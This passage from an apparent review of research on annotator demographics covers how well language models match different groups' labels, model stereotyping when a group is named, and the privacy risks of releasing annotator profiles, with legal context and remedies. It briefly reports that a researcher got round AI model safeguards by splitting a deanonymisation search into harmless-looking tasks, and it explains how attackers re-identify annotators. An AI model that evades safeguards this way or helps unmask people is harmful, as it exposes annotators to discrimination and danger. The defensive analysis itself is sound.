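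Their figures for single generations support this explanation. In Spanish, ChatGPT correlated at 0.282 with Gen Y and 0.235 with Gen Z, the two generations that make up the younger group. Both figures were lower than its correlation with the combined group, and the same happened in English and Italian. Averaging over more labels would produce this pattern, but a shared outlook wouldn't.

In Hindi, group size alone should have lowered the older annotators' correlation to about 0.16, so the actual 0.263 may indicate that ChatGPT matches older readers more closely, but the group had only three annotators. ChatGPT was also poor at recognising irony in some languages. It scored below random guessing on Dutch and Portuguese replies, so its correlations there are weak evidence of whose sense of irony it reproduces.

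Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, later compared the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with 1,000 individual labels from the English part of MultiPICo rather than with group averages. The model's error rate was between 25% and 39% for every group, and they found no significant differences by gender, age, ethnicity or nationality after correcting for the number of tests. A sample of that size could miss a small difference, but MultiPICo gives little reason to think that language models share young people's sense of irony in particular.

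### When one annotator represents a country

For the second test, Casola and colleagues used PolyLM, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters. The reference label for each reply was the majority vote of the annotators who shared a given trait, such as women or British people. PolyLM then labelled the replies with a plain prompt, a prompt that named the trait ("You are British"), or a prompt that named the trait and gave six example replies on which that group had agreed among themselves and differed from everyone else.

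The results varied by language. On German women's labels, F1 for irony rose from 0.364 with the plain prompt to 0.404 with the trait and 0.414 with the examples. On English-speaking women's labels, it fell from 0.408 to 0.352 with the trait and 0.380 with the examples. In French, PolyLM almost never predicted irony until it received examples, and in Arabic even the examples didn't help.

Many of these reference labels come from a single annotator. English replies have 4.7 labels each on average, and the annotators are of five nationalities. If the nationalities are spread evenly and at random, about 35% of the replies would have no label from an Irish annotator and 41% would have exactly one. More than 60% of the "Irish majority labels" would then come from one person.

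This limits any model's score. If 70% of Irish readers would call a reply ironic, a model that correctly predicts the Irish majority will still disagree with a randomly chosen Irish annotator 30% of the time. It would disagree with the majority vote of three such annotators 22% of the time. Models therefore tend to score higher against groups with more annotators, whichever group's views they reflect.

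Noise in the reference labels also hides part of any real benefit from naming a group. Suppose only 30% of Indian readers would call that reply ironic, and a model correctly switches from "not ironic" to "ironic" when the prompt says the reader is Irish. The switch will raise its score in 70% of cases and lower it in 30%, so on average only 40% of the improvement appears in the score. For the five English-speaking nationalities, naming the country changed F1 by between −0.012 and +0.019. Each test had roughly 390 replies, of which perhaps 120 were ironic, so a few replies could account for these changes.

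*PERSEID* (Basile, Casola and colleagues, 2024) tests models on the Italian part of MultiPICo without using majority labels. A model predicts each of the 4,790 individual labels four times, once with no information about the annotator and then with their generation, their gender, or both. Using individual labels avoids ties and one-person majorities, but because F1 is calculated over all the labels together, a gain for one group can cancel out a loss for another. The age comparison is also very narrow, because the Italian part has only one older annotator and the prompts describe everyone else as "a young person" of Generation Y or Z.

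Results on other tasks were just as mixed. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 models on seven datasets for toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance. Adding a demographic profile to the prompt changed more than 80% of one model's answers in the most extreme case, and raised accuracy by up to eight points. It tended to help with toxicity and sentiment, but not with stance. Just paraphrasing the instruction changed up to 35% of another model's answers.

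Some of the gains probably had nothing to do with demographics. Five of the seven datasets had no annotator profiles, so Beck and colleagues used profiles of annotators from a different dataset, who had never seen the texts. Accuracy still rose on some of these five datasets. They prompted the model once with each profile and took the majority answer, so the improvement may come from combining several differently worded prompts.

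### Whose ratings 23 open models match

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) is the most detailed test so far and covers both questions. Twenty-three open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. The human ratings came from Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 collection. Occhipinti and colleagues removed groups with too few members, including non-binary and Hispanic annotators, which left 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 people.

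They compared the probability a model gave to each of the five answers with the share of a group's annotators who chose that answer. In one example, eight people and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rated the offensiveness of a comment attacking politicians who legislate about women's bodies.

| Rating | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
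| Four women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama, no group named | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Llama, as a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Llama, as a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

The men and the women have the same average rating, so a comparison of averages would treat them as identical. Occhipinti and colleagues instead used the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one row into another:

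EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|,

where P₂, for example, is the model's total probability for ratings 1 and 2, and Q₂ is the share of people who gave one of those ratings. For the women and Llama "as a woman", this gives 0.34 + 0.47 + 0.24 + 0.25 = 1.30. The largest possible distance is 4, so they report the similarity 1 − EMD/4, here about 0.67. Without a named group, Llama's similarity to the women was 0.64. Naming men raised its similarity to the men from 0.76 to 0.91.

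When the prompt named no group, nearly all the models matched White annotators better than Black annotators. The average difference in similarity was 0.047 for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.089 for models without that tuning. The models matched men and women about equally well. When Occhipinti and colleagues combined the three tasks, the models matched college-educated annotators best, but on offensiveness, nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closest to annotators with a high-school education or less.

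The number of annotators affects these scores too, because many of the Black and Asian groups contain only one annotator per text. With a single annotator as the reference, a less accurate prediction of the group's ratings can get a better score. For example, if a group splits 60 to 40 between ratings 1 and 2, a model that predicts exactly this split will be 0.48 steps away, on average, from the rating of one randomly chosen member. A model that puts all its probability on 1 will be only 0.40 steps away.

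To deal with the unequal numbers, Occhipinti and colleagues randomly kept one rating per group for each text and recalculated the gaps. For models without instruction tuning, the gaps shrank considerably and some reversed. Every instruction-tuned model still matched White annotators better than Black annotators, and ten of the twelve still matched college-educated annotators better than those without a college education. The researchers therefore trust the order of the groups but not the size of the gaps.

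Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, found the same racial gap in two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, using about 219,000 labels from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. The models correlated better with White than with Black annotators, which was the only difference between groups that held in all five datasets. They matched women better than men in every dataset but one, where the the difference was reversed.

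White annotators far outnumber Black annotators in these datasets, so the Black annotators' averages are noisier, which again accounts for part of the gap. On POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, GPT-4o mini correlated at 0.67 with White annotators' averages and 0.42 with Black annotators' averages, and the unequal numbers of ratings could produce roughly that gap on their own. But Alipour and colleagues also checked how often the models gave the same label as an individual annotator, and the models still matched White annotators more often.

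Gender and ethnicity explained very little of this agreement, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015 (roughly comparable to the share of variance explained). The pseudo-R² rose to 0.213 when Alipour and colleagues added how contested a text was, how severe an annotator was compared with others, and how close the annotator's label was to their group's average.

This does not mean that other causes explain the racial gap. The measures of severity and closeness come from the same labels that the models are supposed to match, so they are bound to predict agreement well. And if Black annotators rate comments as more offensive because of their experiences, severity is part of how race affects agreement, and controlling for it would remove some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

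### Naming a group in the prompt

Occhipinti and colleagues next added a profile to the prompt, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are Black", and measured whether each model moved closer to that group's ratings. Averaged over all groups, the profiles made almost no difference to the twelve instruction-tuned models. But the models moved slightly closer to the ratings of White annotators and of men, and further from those of Black and Asian annotators and from those of women. The shifts away were largest for ratings of offensiveness.

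| Group named | How far the group's ratings differ from the overall average | How far naming the group shifts the models' ratings | Change in similarity to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Black women | +0.061 | +0.104 | −0.087 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |
| Asian annotators | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |

The first two columns of figures use a scale from 0 to 1, so +0.052 is about a fifth of a point on the original five-point scale. A fall of 0.074 in similarity means that naming Black annotators moved the predictions about 0.3 points further from their answers.

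Occhipinti and colleagues see this as stereotyping. Black annotators rated the comments as more offensive than the average annotator did, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women rated them almost exactly as the average annotator did, yet naming women raised the models' ratings. On politeness, Asian annotators gave slightly lower ratings than average, but naming them raised the models' ratings.

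The models must have moved further from Black annotators' average because their ratings were already too high for everyone; exaggerating the group's difference can't explain the loss alone. A model that started at the overall human average would have been 0.052 below Black annotators' average, and raising its ratings by 0.080 would have left it closer, at 0.028 above. Occhipinti and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the more similarity it lost (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, the models started too low, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58, so raising their ratings usually helped, even though only five of the eleven profiles shifted them in the direction in which the group differed.

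The size of the harm depends partly on each model's general severity, and another set of models might show gains where these show losses. Neither a gain nor a loss would mean that a model had reproduced the group's judgments. The human figure of +0.052 is also uncertain, because it comes from only about thirty Black annotators.

Models can also flatten a group by treating its members as more alike than they are. Of the four women who rated the comment about politicians, two found it harmless and one found it very offensive, but Llama, answering "as a woman", gave the lowest rating a probability of 84%. In 2025 Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson warned that replacing human participants with language models risks misportraying and flattening identity groups.

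### Before and after instruction tuning

Occhipinti and colleagues tested a base version and an instruction-tuned version of eleven models. Base models have only learned to continue text, while instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests and give suitable answers. Before a group was named, the tuned models matched the human ratings better, by 0.077 on average. But naming a group improved the match for ten of the eleven base models, and the average effect across the base models was positive for every group.

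One possible reason is that base models spread their probability over all five answers, so almost any change might bring them closer to some human distribution. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by checking only whether a model's most likely answer matched the group's most common one. The gain for base models was larger on this measure (0.032, compared with 0.014), so their top answers did improve.

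That doesn't show that base models know more about the groups. Their offensiveness ratings had also started too high, and naming almost any group lowered them, by 0.070 for White annotators and by 0.026 for women, whose ratings don't differ from the average. Most plausibly, a profile moves base models' ratings towards human ratings in general and moves tuned models' ratings away from them.

Because the experiment compares two versions of the same model, instruction tuning is a likely source of the difference, but developers combine several kinds of training at this stage, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The two versions also received the same words in different formats. The losses for tuned models didn't depend on the wording of the profile. When Occhipinti and colleagues rewrote it as a short interview in which the annotator introduces themselves, the average effect became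 negative for all sixteen groups. Larger models didn't respond better to profiles than smaller ones.

### Asking for a percentage

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, got a more favourable result when they asked models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. Each of the 120 comments had yes-or-no answers from at least 50 members of the group in question, so the reference percentages were far more reliable than those in MultiPICo. They also asked people to estimate the same percentages.

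A single estimate from a GPT model of what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic was more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate the percentage, and women were especially inaccurate about men. One model estimate of women's judgments was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct answers.

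Matching a few direct answers is a fairly low bar, because they estimate a percentage only roughly. If a share p of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of k yes-or-no answers has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k. With p = 0.3 and k = 4, this is 0.0525, or a typical error of 23 percentage points. A model with that typical error is as good as four people, but a dataset maker who can recruit 20 members of the group will get a much better estimate from them.

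An accurate estimate of women's judgments may also just be an accurate estimate of readers' judgments in general. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether estimates captured the difference between men's and non-binary people's judgments of each comment. People did significantly better at this than most of the models. Occhipinti and colleagues likewise found that models can be good at judging a text but poor at judging how one group's view of it differs from another's.

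Amin and colleagues also used the smaller DICES set and found larger errors for more specific groups, such as those defined by race, gender and education together. Some of that increase may be noise, since more specific groups have fewer raters. But the models also did worse for Black raters than for White raters, and the two groups are almost the same size in DICES.

Letting a model reason before answering sometimes made its estimates worse, particularly for non-binary people. In the reasoning that Amin and colleagues inspected, the models often stopped estimating how many people would object and instead assessed whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt also affected the errors considerably, sometimes enough to change whether the model or the people did better.

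### Correcting model labels with a human sample

Mehrotra and colleagues tested several leading commercial models from early 2026, whose developers have since released stronger ones. They used 1,000 individual POPQUORN ratings of how polite emails are and 1,000 of how offensive comments are. The models rated the same texts with a plain prompt, with ten randomly chosen examples of human ratings, or with a profile of the annotator's gender, age and education. The table shows how far, on average, the models' estimates for demographic groups were from the human figures, in percentage points.

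| Model | Politeness: plain | Politeness: examples | Politeness: profile | Offensiveness: plain | Offensiveness: examples | Offensiveness: profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 18.7 | 13.5 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 5.0 | 14.3 |

Profiles made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse on offensiveness. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, a profile raised the error on offensiveness from 28.9 to 48.4, while ten examples lowered it to 5.3. The examples contained no information about any particular group, so they must have helped mainly by showing the model how people use the scale.

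Mehrotra and colleagues use prediction-powered inference to correct the models' labels with a small number of human ones, instead of looking for a better prompt. In the simplest form of this technique, a model labels every text, people from the group label a random sample, and the researcher adjusts the model's overall figure by the average difference between the model's and the people's labels on that sample. For example, a model might label 50% of all comments offensive. If it labels 45% of the sampled comments offensive and annotators over fifty label 30% of the same comments offensive, the difference is 15 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for annotators over fifty is 50 − 15 = 35%.

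The researcher can also calculate a confidence interval that reflects the size of the human sample. Intervals based on GPT-5.2's labels alone are too narrow because they account for chance but not for bias. For offensiveness by age group, 95% intervals from the plain prompt contained the human figure in only 12% of trials. Correcting them with 200 human labels raised this to 95%.

Mehrotra and colleagues add a way to decide whom to ask for labels. They collect 100 human labels at random and use them to predict for which demographic profiles the model makes the largest errors. They then collect another 100 labels, with more of them from people with those profiles, and weight the results so that the extra labels don't distort the estimates. On offensiveness, this reduced the error for people aged 50 and over to 5.2 points, compared with 5.6 for random sampling and 25 to 28 for GPT-5.2 alone.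 But the average error across the three age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0. The targeted method is useful mainly to researchers who care most about the group that the model represents worst. It also requires more work from that group, and Mehrotra and colleagues say that the pay should reflect this.

They don't report how accurate the 200 human labels would have been without any model, so it is hard to tell how much the model's labels contribute. The correction also depends on having annotators from the group. Only about 46 of the 1,000 politeness ratings came from people aged 50 or over, and a random sample of 200 included nine of them on average. The corrected estimate for this age group was still off by 13.6 points. Targeted sampling raised the number from nine to twelve, and the error fell to 11.2 points.

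## What annotators say about demographic questions, and how their records can identify them

Every comparison between demographic groups relies on annotators describing themselves correctly, but some workers say they give false answers when a question feels too private. If a dataset is released with these descriptions, strangers can also read them alongside the annotators' opinions.

### A survey of Mechanical Turk workers

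For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) posted a ten-minute survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid $2.50 per response. They collected 207 responses within a week, all from workers in the United States. Respondents had to be adults, fluent in English, with at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rate of 97%. This rate is lower than many researchers require because Huang and colleagues wanted to hear from workers whom a stricter filter would exclude.

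They then removed spam and incomplete surveys. They report dropping 59, which would leave 148, but their percentages are consistent only with 152. One figure, 9.87%, is 15 out of 152 and doesn't match any whole number out of 148. The difference is too small to affect the findings.

One survey item let people tick every type of question that "will cause you to answer untruthfully". Age was the most common choice, at 52.0% (79 people), followed by gender at 41.5% (63) and education at 32.2% (49). Fewer people ticked questions about offensive content (20.4%) or mental health (18.4%). The 15 people who ticked "other" mostly mentioned requests for a name, phone number or zip code.

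Someone who once lied to a suspicious-looking survey would tick the same box as someone who lies every time, so these answers don't show that half the ages in a dataset are false. The list also had no "none of these" option, so workers who had never lied about anything on it had to leave the question blank. If Huang and colleagues treated blanks as incomplete surveys, they removed some of the most honest respondents.

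Other answers suggest that some people ticked boxes carelessly. About 70% said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they could elsewhere, although an earlier study had put the platform's median wage at $1.77 an hour. People were as likely to say that questions about age had failed to capture their identity as to say this about gender (38.2% each), though it is hard to see what an age question would miss. The survey is decent evidence that false answers are common enough to worry about, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are.

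The reasons for answering untruthfully are easier to interpret. Almost 80% said they would do so if a question felt like a violation of privacy, and 17% if they feared the answer might be used against them. Huang and colleagues also quote a worker on Reddit who answers honestly except about mental health. Some requesters (the people who post tasks) have asked the police to check on a worker's welfare, and this worker won't risk that for an extra $2.

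Huang and colleagues also asked which questions make people abandon a task. They report that 23.7% named offensive content and 19.1% mental health, but give no figures for demographic questions, so it is unclear how many workers would leave when asked about their ethnicity and how many would stay and give a false answer. False answers are worse for a dataset's users, who can see which answers are missing but not which are false.

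These findings may not apply to MultiPICo, which takes its annotators' demographics from Prolific's records. People fill in a Prolific profile before they know which studies will use it. They might be less suspicious of the questions then, or they might tailor their answers to qualify for more work.

### Contradictory records

Users can sometimes catch errors when a dataset stores the same fact more than once. In the toxicity data of Deepak Kumar and colleagues, each label comes with a copy of the annotator's attributes, and for some annotators the copies differ, so that one person may appear, for example, in two age groups.

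Kumar and colleagues collected the labels over several months, long enough for some annotators to have a birthday or finish a degree. Orlikowski and colleagues, who used these data in 2023, therefore couldn't tell whether differences between a person's answers were mistakes or real changes. They kept each person's most frequent answer, and if no answer was clearly the most frequent, they changed the entry to "prefer not to say".

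That category now mixes people who declined to answer with people who contradicted themselves. Of the 5,002 annotators in the sample, it contains 647 for education, 568 for age, 412 for gender and 346 for sexual orientation. Education and age may rank above sexual orientation, where the most refusals might be expected, partly because they change more often and so produce more conflicts.

Random errors in the records make groups look more alike than they are. In the earlier example, 65% of younger annotators and 55% of older ones call a reply ironic. If the groups are equally large and a share e of each appears under the wrong age, then

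recorded gap = true gap × (1 − 2e).

With e = 0.1, the figures become 64% and 56%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to eight. Some of the small differences reported between groups may therefore be slightly larger in reality. Errors that aren't random can instead widen a gap. If people who rush through tasks also tend to claim that they are older, their careless labels will look like the views of older readers.

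### From a profile to a person

An accurate demographic profile may be enough to identify the annotator it describes. A quasi-identifier is an attribute that can identify someone only in combination with others. A city may have many 43-year-olds, many nurses and many people born in Peru, but perhaps only one 43-year-old nurse born in Peru.

An attacker who knows a few facts about someone, such as their age, gender and occupation, can search for them in a corpus by discarding every annotator who doesn't match. If only one annotator ID remains, and the person did take part, the attacker can read all the other attributes and labels attached to that ID.

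Privacy researchers measure this risk with k-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed in 1998. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least k people. With k = 5, an attacker who knows someone's whole profile still has at least five candidates. If k is only 1, at least one person has a unique profile.

MultiPICo's Italian part has 24 annotators. Two genders and four generations make eight cells, but by Casola and colleagues' counts, the Italian annotators fill at most five. Nobody is a Baby Boomer, and only one person belongs to Generation X. Nobody else shares that person's cell, so k is already 1. The other 23 are in four cells, with about six people in each if men and women are evenly spread.

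Adding student status and the six employment categories raises the number of cells to 96, four times the number of annotators. Only one annotator is not in paid work and only one is about to start a job, so employment alone singles out each of them. The ethnicity entry "Mixed" also belongs to only one annotator.

The table shows estimates of how many of the 24 would have a unique profile if half were women, the attributes were unrelated, and ages were spread evenly within each generation.

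| What the attacker knows | Possible combinations | Annotators alone in their cell |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, generation | 8 | 1 |
| Gender, generation, student status | 16 | 2 |
| Gender, generation, student status, employment | 96 | 11 |
| Gender, exact age (18 to 57) | 80 | 16 |

The true figure in the third row is probably somewhat lower, because attributes such as age and student status are correlated. The last row matters because MultiPICo includes exact ages. The sample row that Basile and colleagues print also gives the annotator's country of birth, country of residence and ID, and the time of the label to the second. Casola and colleagues write that they took measures to protect annotators' privacy, but their example, masking the usernames in posts, protects the people who wrote the posts.

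An annotator who is alone in a cell may still be hard to name, because Italy has many thousands of women aged 31 and the corpus doesn't reveal which of them worked on it. If 50 Prolific users fit a profile and one of them labelled the Italian texts, an attacker who picks one of the 50 at random has a 2% chance of being right. A flatmate who remembers someone labelling jokes for Prolific one afternoon in December 2022 has a much better chance, and the timestamps could confirm the match.

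Annotators in smaller pools are even easier to identify. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025) had five crowd annotators label Reddit threads for language that targets people or groups. They say an appendix gives ten attributes for each annotator, including age, ethnicity, languages and country of birth. It is very unlikely that any two of the five have the same profile.

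A person's labels can be linked even without annotator IDs. The toxicity data that Fleisig and colleagues used had no IDs, but a full set of survey and demographic answers nearly always belonged to a single annotator, so it connected that person's labels. Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2025 that models can also use attributes as an ID for annotators with unusual profiles.

### Platform IDs and AI agents

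A platform's own ID is more dangerous than a profile, because the same ID can appear elsewhere. Lease, Hullman and colleagues (2013) warned in *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* that a Worker ID was also tied to the worker's activity on Amazon's shopping site. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, a simple web search for the ID could bring up the worker's full name, photographs and product reviews. Any requester receives the Worker ID along with the answers, so a researcher who published the IDs in a dataset would have given every reader a way to look up the annotators.

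The search didn't work for everyone. Lease (2013) wrote in an announcement, also titled *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous*, that the weakness exposed some workers' information. In the blog post *Anonymizing MTurk WorkerIDs*, the researcher psadil describes searching for their own ID and finding nothing, possibly because the account was new. In Huang and colleagues' survey, about half the workers knew about the IDs and said this hadn't changed their behaviour.

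An ID can link datasets even if it can't be traced to a name. Suppose annotator A4 has the same platform ID in an irony corpus that records ethnicity and a hate-speech corpus that records religion. Anyone with both files can combine the two profiles into one that fewer people will match.

Huang and colleagues advise researchers always to drop Worker IDs before working with a dataset. If researchers only deleted the IDs, nobody could tell which labels came from the same person. Replacing each ID with a random code keeps that information. The code should differ between datasets, and researchers shouldn't calculate it from the platform ID with a public formula, because anyone with a list of platform IDs could repeat the calculation.

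Matching records used to take patience and some skill, but AI agents that search the web have made it easier, at least for text. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined interviews that Anthropic had published, without names, about the use of AI. With a few prompts to widely available models, Li linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, which in some cases identified the person interviewed. The models' safeguards didn't prevent this, because Li could divide the search into tasks that each looked harmless.

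*AgentDoxx* (2026) extends the search to all 1,250 interviews in the dataset and reports 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking. Nobody can be sure that these matches are correct, because the dataset doesn't contain the true identities.

Both attacks relied on people describing their own work in detail. An annotator who only clicks "ironic" or "not ironic" gives an agent much less to search for. The risk is greater in corpora that include annotators' own writing, such as the emails that POPQUORN's annotators rewrote.

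### What an attacker would gain

An attacker must already know some of an annotator's attributes to find their record, so the danger is what else the record reveals. In MultiPICo, that is an ethnic category, an employment status and roughly 190 judgments of whether a reply was ironic. Most people wouldn't mind much if a colleague saw the judgments, but they might mind the colleague learning that they were unemployed.

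Other corpora contain far more sensitive information. Measuring Hate Speech records annotators' religion, politics, sexual orientation and whether they are transgender. In some places, people could lose their jobs or be in danger if any of these were exposed. The labels can be just as revealing. An annotator who rated dozens of insults against immigrants as harmless has disclosed a political attitude that a demographic form would not show. Annotators who rated attacks on their own group as harmless might face anger from people close to them.

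An annotator's labels can also help an attacker identify them. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of film ratings with approximate dates was enough to single out most subscribers in a dataset that Netflix had released without names. They matched two records to public profiles on IMDb. The same attack would be harder on an annotation corpus, because annotators seldom publish their labels under their own names. But an annotator who complains on a forum about three comments, and says how they rated them, may have revealed enough to be identified.

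For this reason, k-anonymity protects less than it seems to. The usual calculation considers only the demographic attributes, not the labels. K-anonymity also fails to hide an annotator's answer when everyone in the same demographic group gave that answer. If all five women aged 30 to 39 called a joke about a religion acceptable, an attacker who knows that a 35-year-old woman rated it also knows her answer.

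### What the law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) classes ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation as special categories of personal data. Age, gender, nationality and employment status are ordinary personal data. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, write that the law in effect allows organisations to collect special-category data only under strict conditions of meaningful consent. The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU wherever the people they study live, so researchers in Turin must also follow it for Mexican annotators.

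In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait belongs to a special category of personal data. The labels an annotator gives to a long series of political posts might therefore qualify, even if nobody asked about the annotator's politics.

Replacing names with codes usually doesn't take a dataset outside the GDPR. The regulation covers information about anyone who can be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the same coded data can be personal data for the organisation that collected them but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people in them. The Court also treated people's opinions as information about those people, and an annotator's labels presumably count as opinions.

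Researchers who can still match annotator IDs to platform accounts hold personal data. Whether the corpus is also personal data for someone who downloads it depends on how easily they could identify an annotator. A public release is hard to defend as anonymous because an annotator's acquaintances may download it.

Under the GDPR, EU or national law can allow scientific researchers to process special categories of personal data, which include ethnicity, without explicit consent if they apply safeguards such as collecting no more data than they need and replacing names with codes. A company that wants to train a product on annotators' ethnicity will usually need their explicit consent for that purpose.

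MultiPICo's task instructions thanked annotators for their interest in "this research", but the corpus has a CC BY 4.0 licence, which also permits commercial reuse. The licence covers copyright but not the annotators' privacy rights, so a company that downloads the corpus still needs its own legal basis for using the ethnicity column.

The EU's AI Act contains a narrower permission, which suits auditing better than prediction. As adopted in 2024, its Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, wouldn't work. Providers must also keep the data from other parties and delete them after correcting the bias. A provider could use annotators' ethnicity to check whose judgments its training labels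 reflect, but the permission wouldn't cover publishing the ethnicity column.

Many toxicity filters and chatbots fall outside the Act's high-risk category. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and models as part of the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026. Parliament and the member states can change the Commission's wording, so developers who want to use the wider permission need to check its conditions in the amended Act.

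### What each remedy costs

Dataset makers can reduce these risks in several ways, but each takes away something that users of the data might need.

| Remedy | What users lose |
|---|---|
| Coarser categories | Any sign of the smallest groups |
| Group-level release | The connection between one person's labels |
| Controlled access | Open reuse and easy checking by outsiders |
| Differential privacy | Accurate figures for small groups |
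| Less invasive questions | The means to audit by demographic group |
| Withdrawal of consent | The person's labels, and a stable dataset |

The easiest remedy is to publish less detail. MultiPICo could drop exact ages, timestamps and countries of birth and residence without affecting any of the analyses that Casola and colleagues report by generation. The only Italian annotator in Generation X would still be in a group of one. Merging Generations X and Y would put 16 people in one age band and 8 in the other. With an even split by gender, the smallest group would have four people. But users could no longer see that only one person over 41 annotated the Italian texts, which is one of the most useful facts an auditor can learn from the corpus.

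Dataset makers could instead release totals for each group, such as how many women called each reply ironic. If a group has only one member, its total reveals that person's label, which happens often in MultiPICo because each reply has only five labels. Totals for a whole language are safer, but users can't train a model on them or use them to test a new combination of attributes.

Controlled access leaves the data intact. Researchers apply for the full file, say what they want it for and promise not to identify anyone, while the public gets a version without demographics. The dataset's makers have to judge applications for years, and they can't easily detect a broken promise. Controlled access also comes too late for a corpus that is already public, because nobody can recall the copies.

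Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. Before publishing a statistic, its makers add random noise, chosen so that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were different. For two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results S,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S).

A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. If the makers publish the average share of replies that a group of n annotators called ironic, one person can change this average by at most 1/n, and a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/(nε). With ε = 1, that is 1.4 percentage points for a group of 100 but about 11 points for MultiPICo's 13 Baby Boomers, which would hide a ten-point difference between generations. Each further statistic adds to the privacy loss, so the makers must add more noise or limit how many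 questions users can ask.

The makers can also add the noise to the attributes, for instance by switching each annotator's recorded age group with a probability of 10%. Users who know this error rate can correct for it on average by dividing the recorded gap of eight points by 0.8. They can't correct for annotators' lies this way, because nobody knows how common the lies are. Switching gives only modest protection, since nine out of ten entries are still correct.

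Fleisig and colleagues suggest asking annotators less sensitive questions, because they worry about asking for traits that can expose people to discrimination, such as sexual orientation. In their experiment, answers about people's online habits and opinions improved predictions as much as demographics did, though using both worked best.

For prediction, developers may therefore be able to leave out many of the demographic questions. Auditors still need them, because the websites a person likes don't reveal whether Black annotators are missing from the pool. Questions about habits and opinions may be less invasive, but a long list of answers to them can be as distinctive as someone's age and occupation. The same survey also asked whether people had been the target of online abuse, which is sensitive information.

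Consent gives annotators some control over their data. In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) published 638,180 judgments of how similar faces look, each with the annotator's ID, age, nationality, ancestry and gender. Their 1,645 annotators had consented to the use of their study data. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that organisations may later use such data in ways people didn't expect when they agreed, and the risk is greater when anyone can download the data.

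Under the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent at any time, although this doesn't make earlier use of their data unlawful. To honour a withdrawal, a dataset's makers have to find the person's rows, so they must keep a file that connects annotator IDs to platform accounts. That file is also the most attractive target for an attacker. Huang and colleagues never linked Worker IDs to the survey answers and planned to delete the IDs once they had paid everyone. This protected the respondents well, but it meant that none of them could later have their answers removed.

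A withdrawal can also limit what researchers can study with a small corpus. If the oldest Italian annotator in MultiPICo withdrew, about 200 replies would each lose a label, and the Italian part would have no annotator over 41. Researchers with an earlier copy would still have that person's labels, and models already trained on them would not change.

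## Arguments about whose judgments a model should reflect

The privacy risks of recording annotators' attributes are easier to accept if the differences those attributes reveal are useful. A moderation filter has to hide a post or leave it up even when two groups of annotators disagree about it. Researchers have proposed several rules for such cases, and these rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same labels.

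### One post under several rules

Akhtar and colleagues built the HS-Brexit corpus by using keywords about immigration and Islam to select 1,120 tweets from the days around the 2016 referendum. Six volunteers labelled every tweet. Three were first- or second-generation immigrant students of Muslim background, and three were researchers of Western background.

An invented post in the style of the corpus reads, "Last chance to stop the Muslim invasion." Of the three immigrants, T1 and T2 call it hateful, but T3 does not. The three researchers, C1 to C3, all call it not hateful.

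| Rule | Output |
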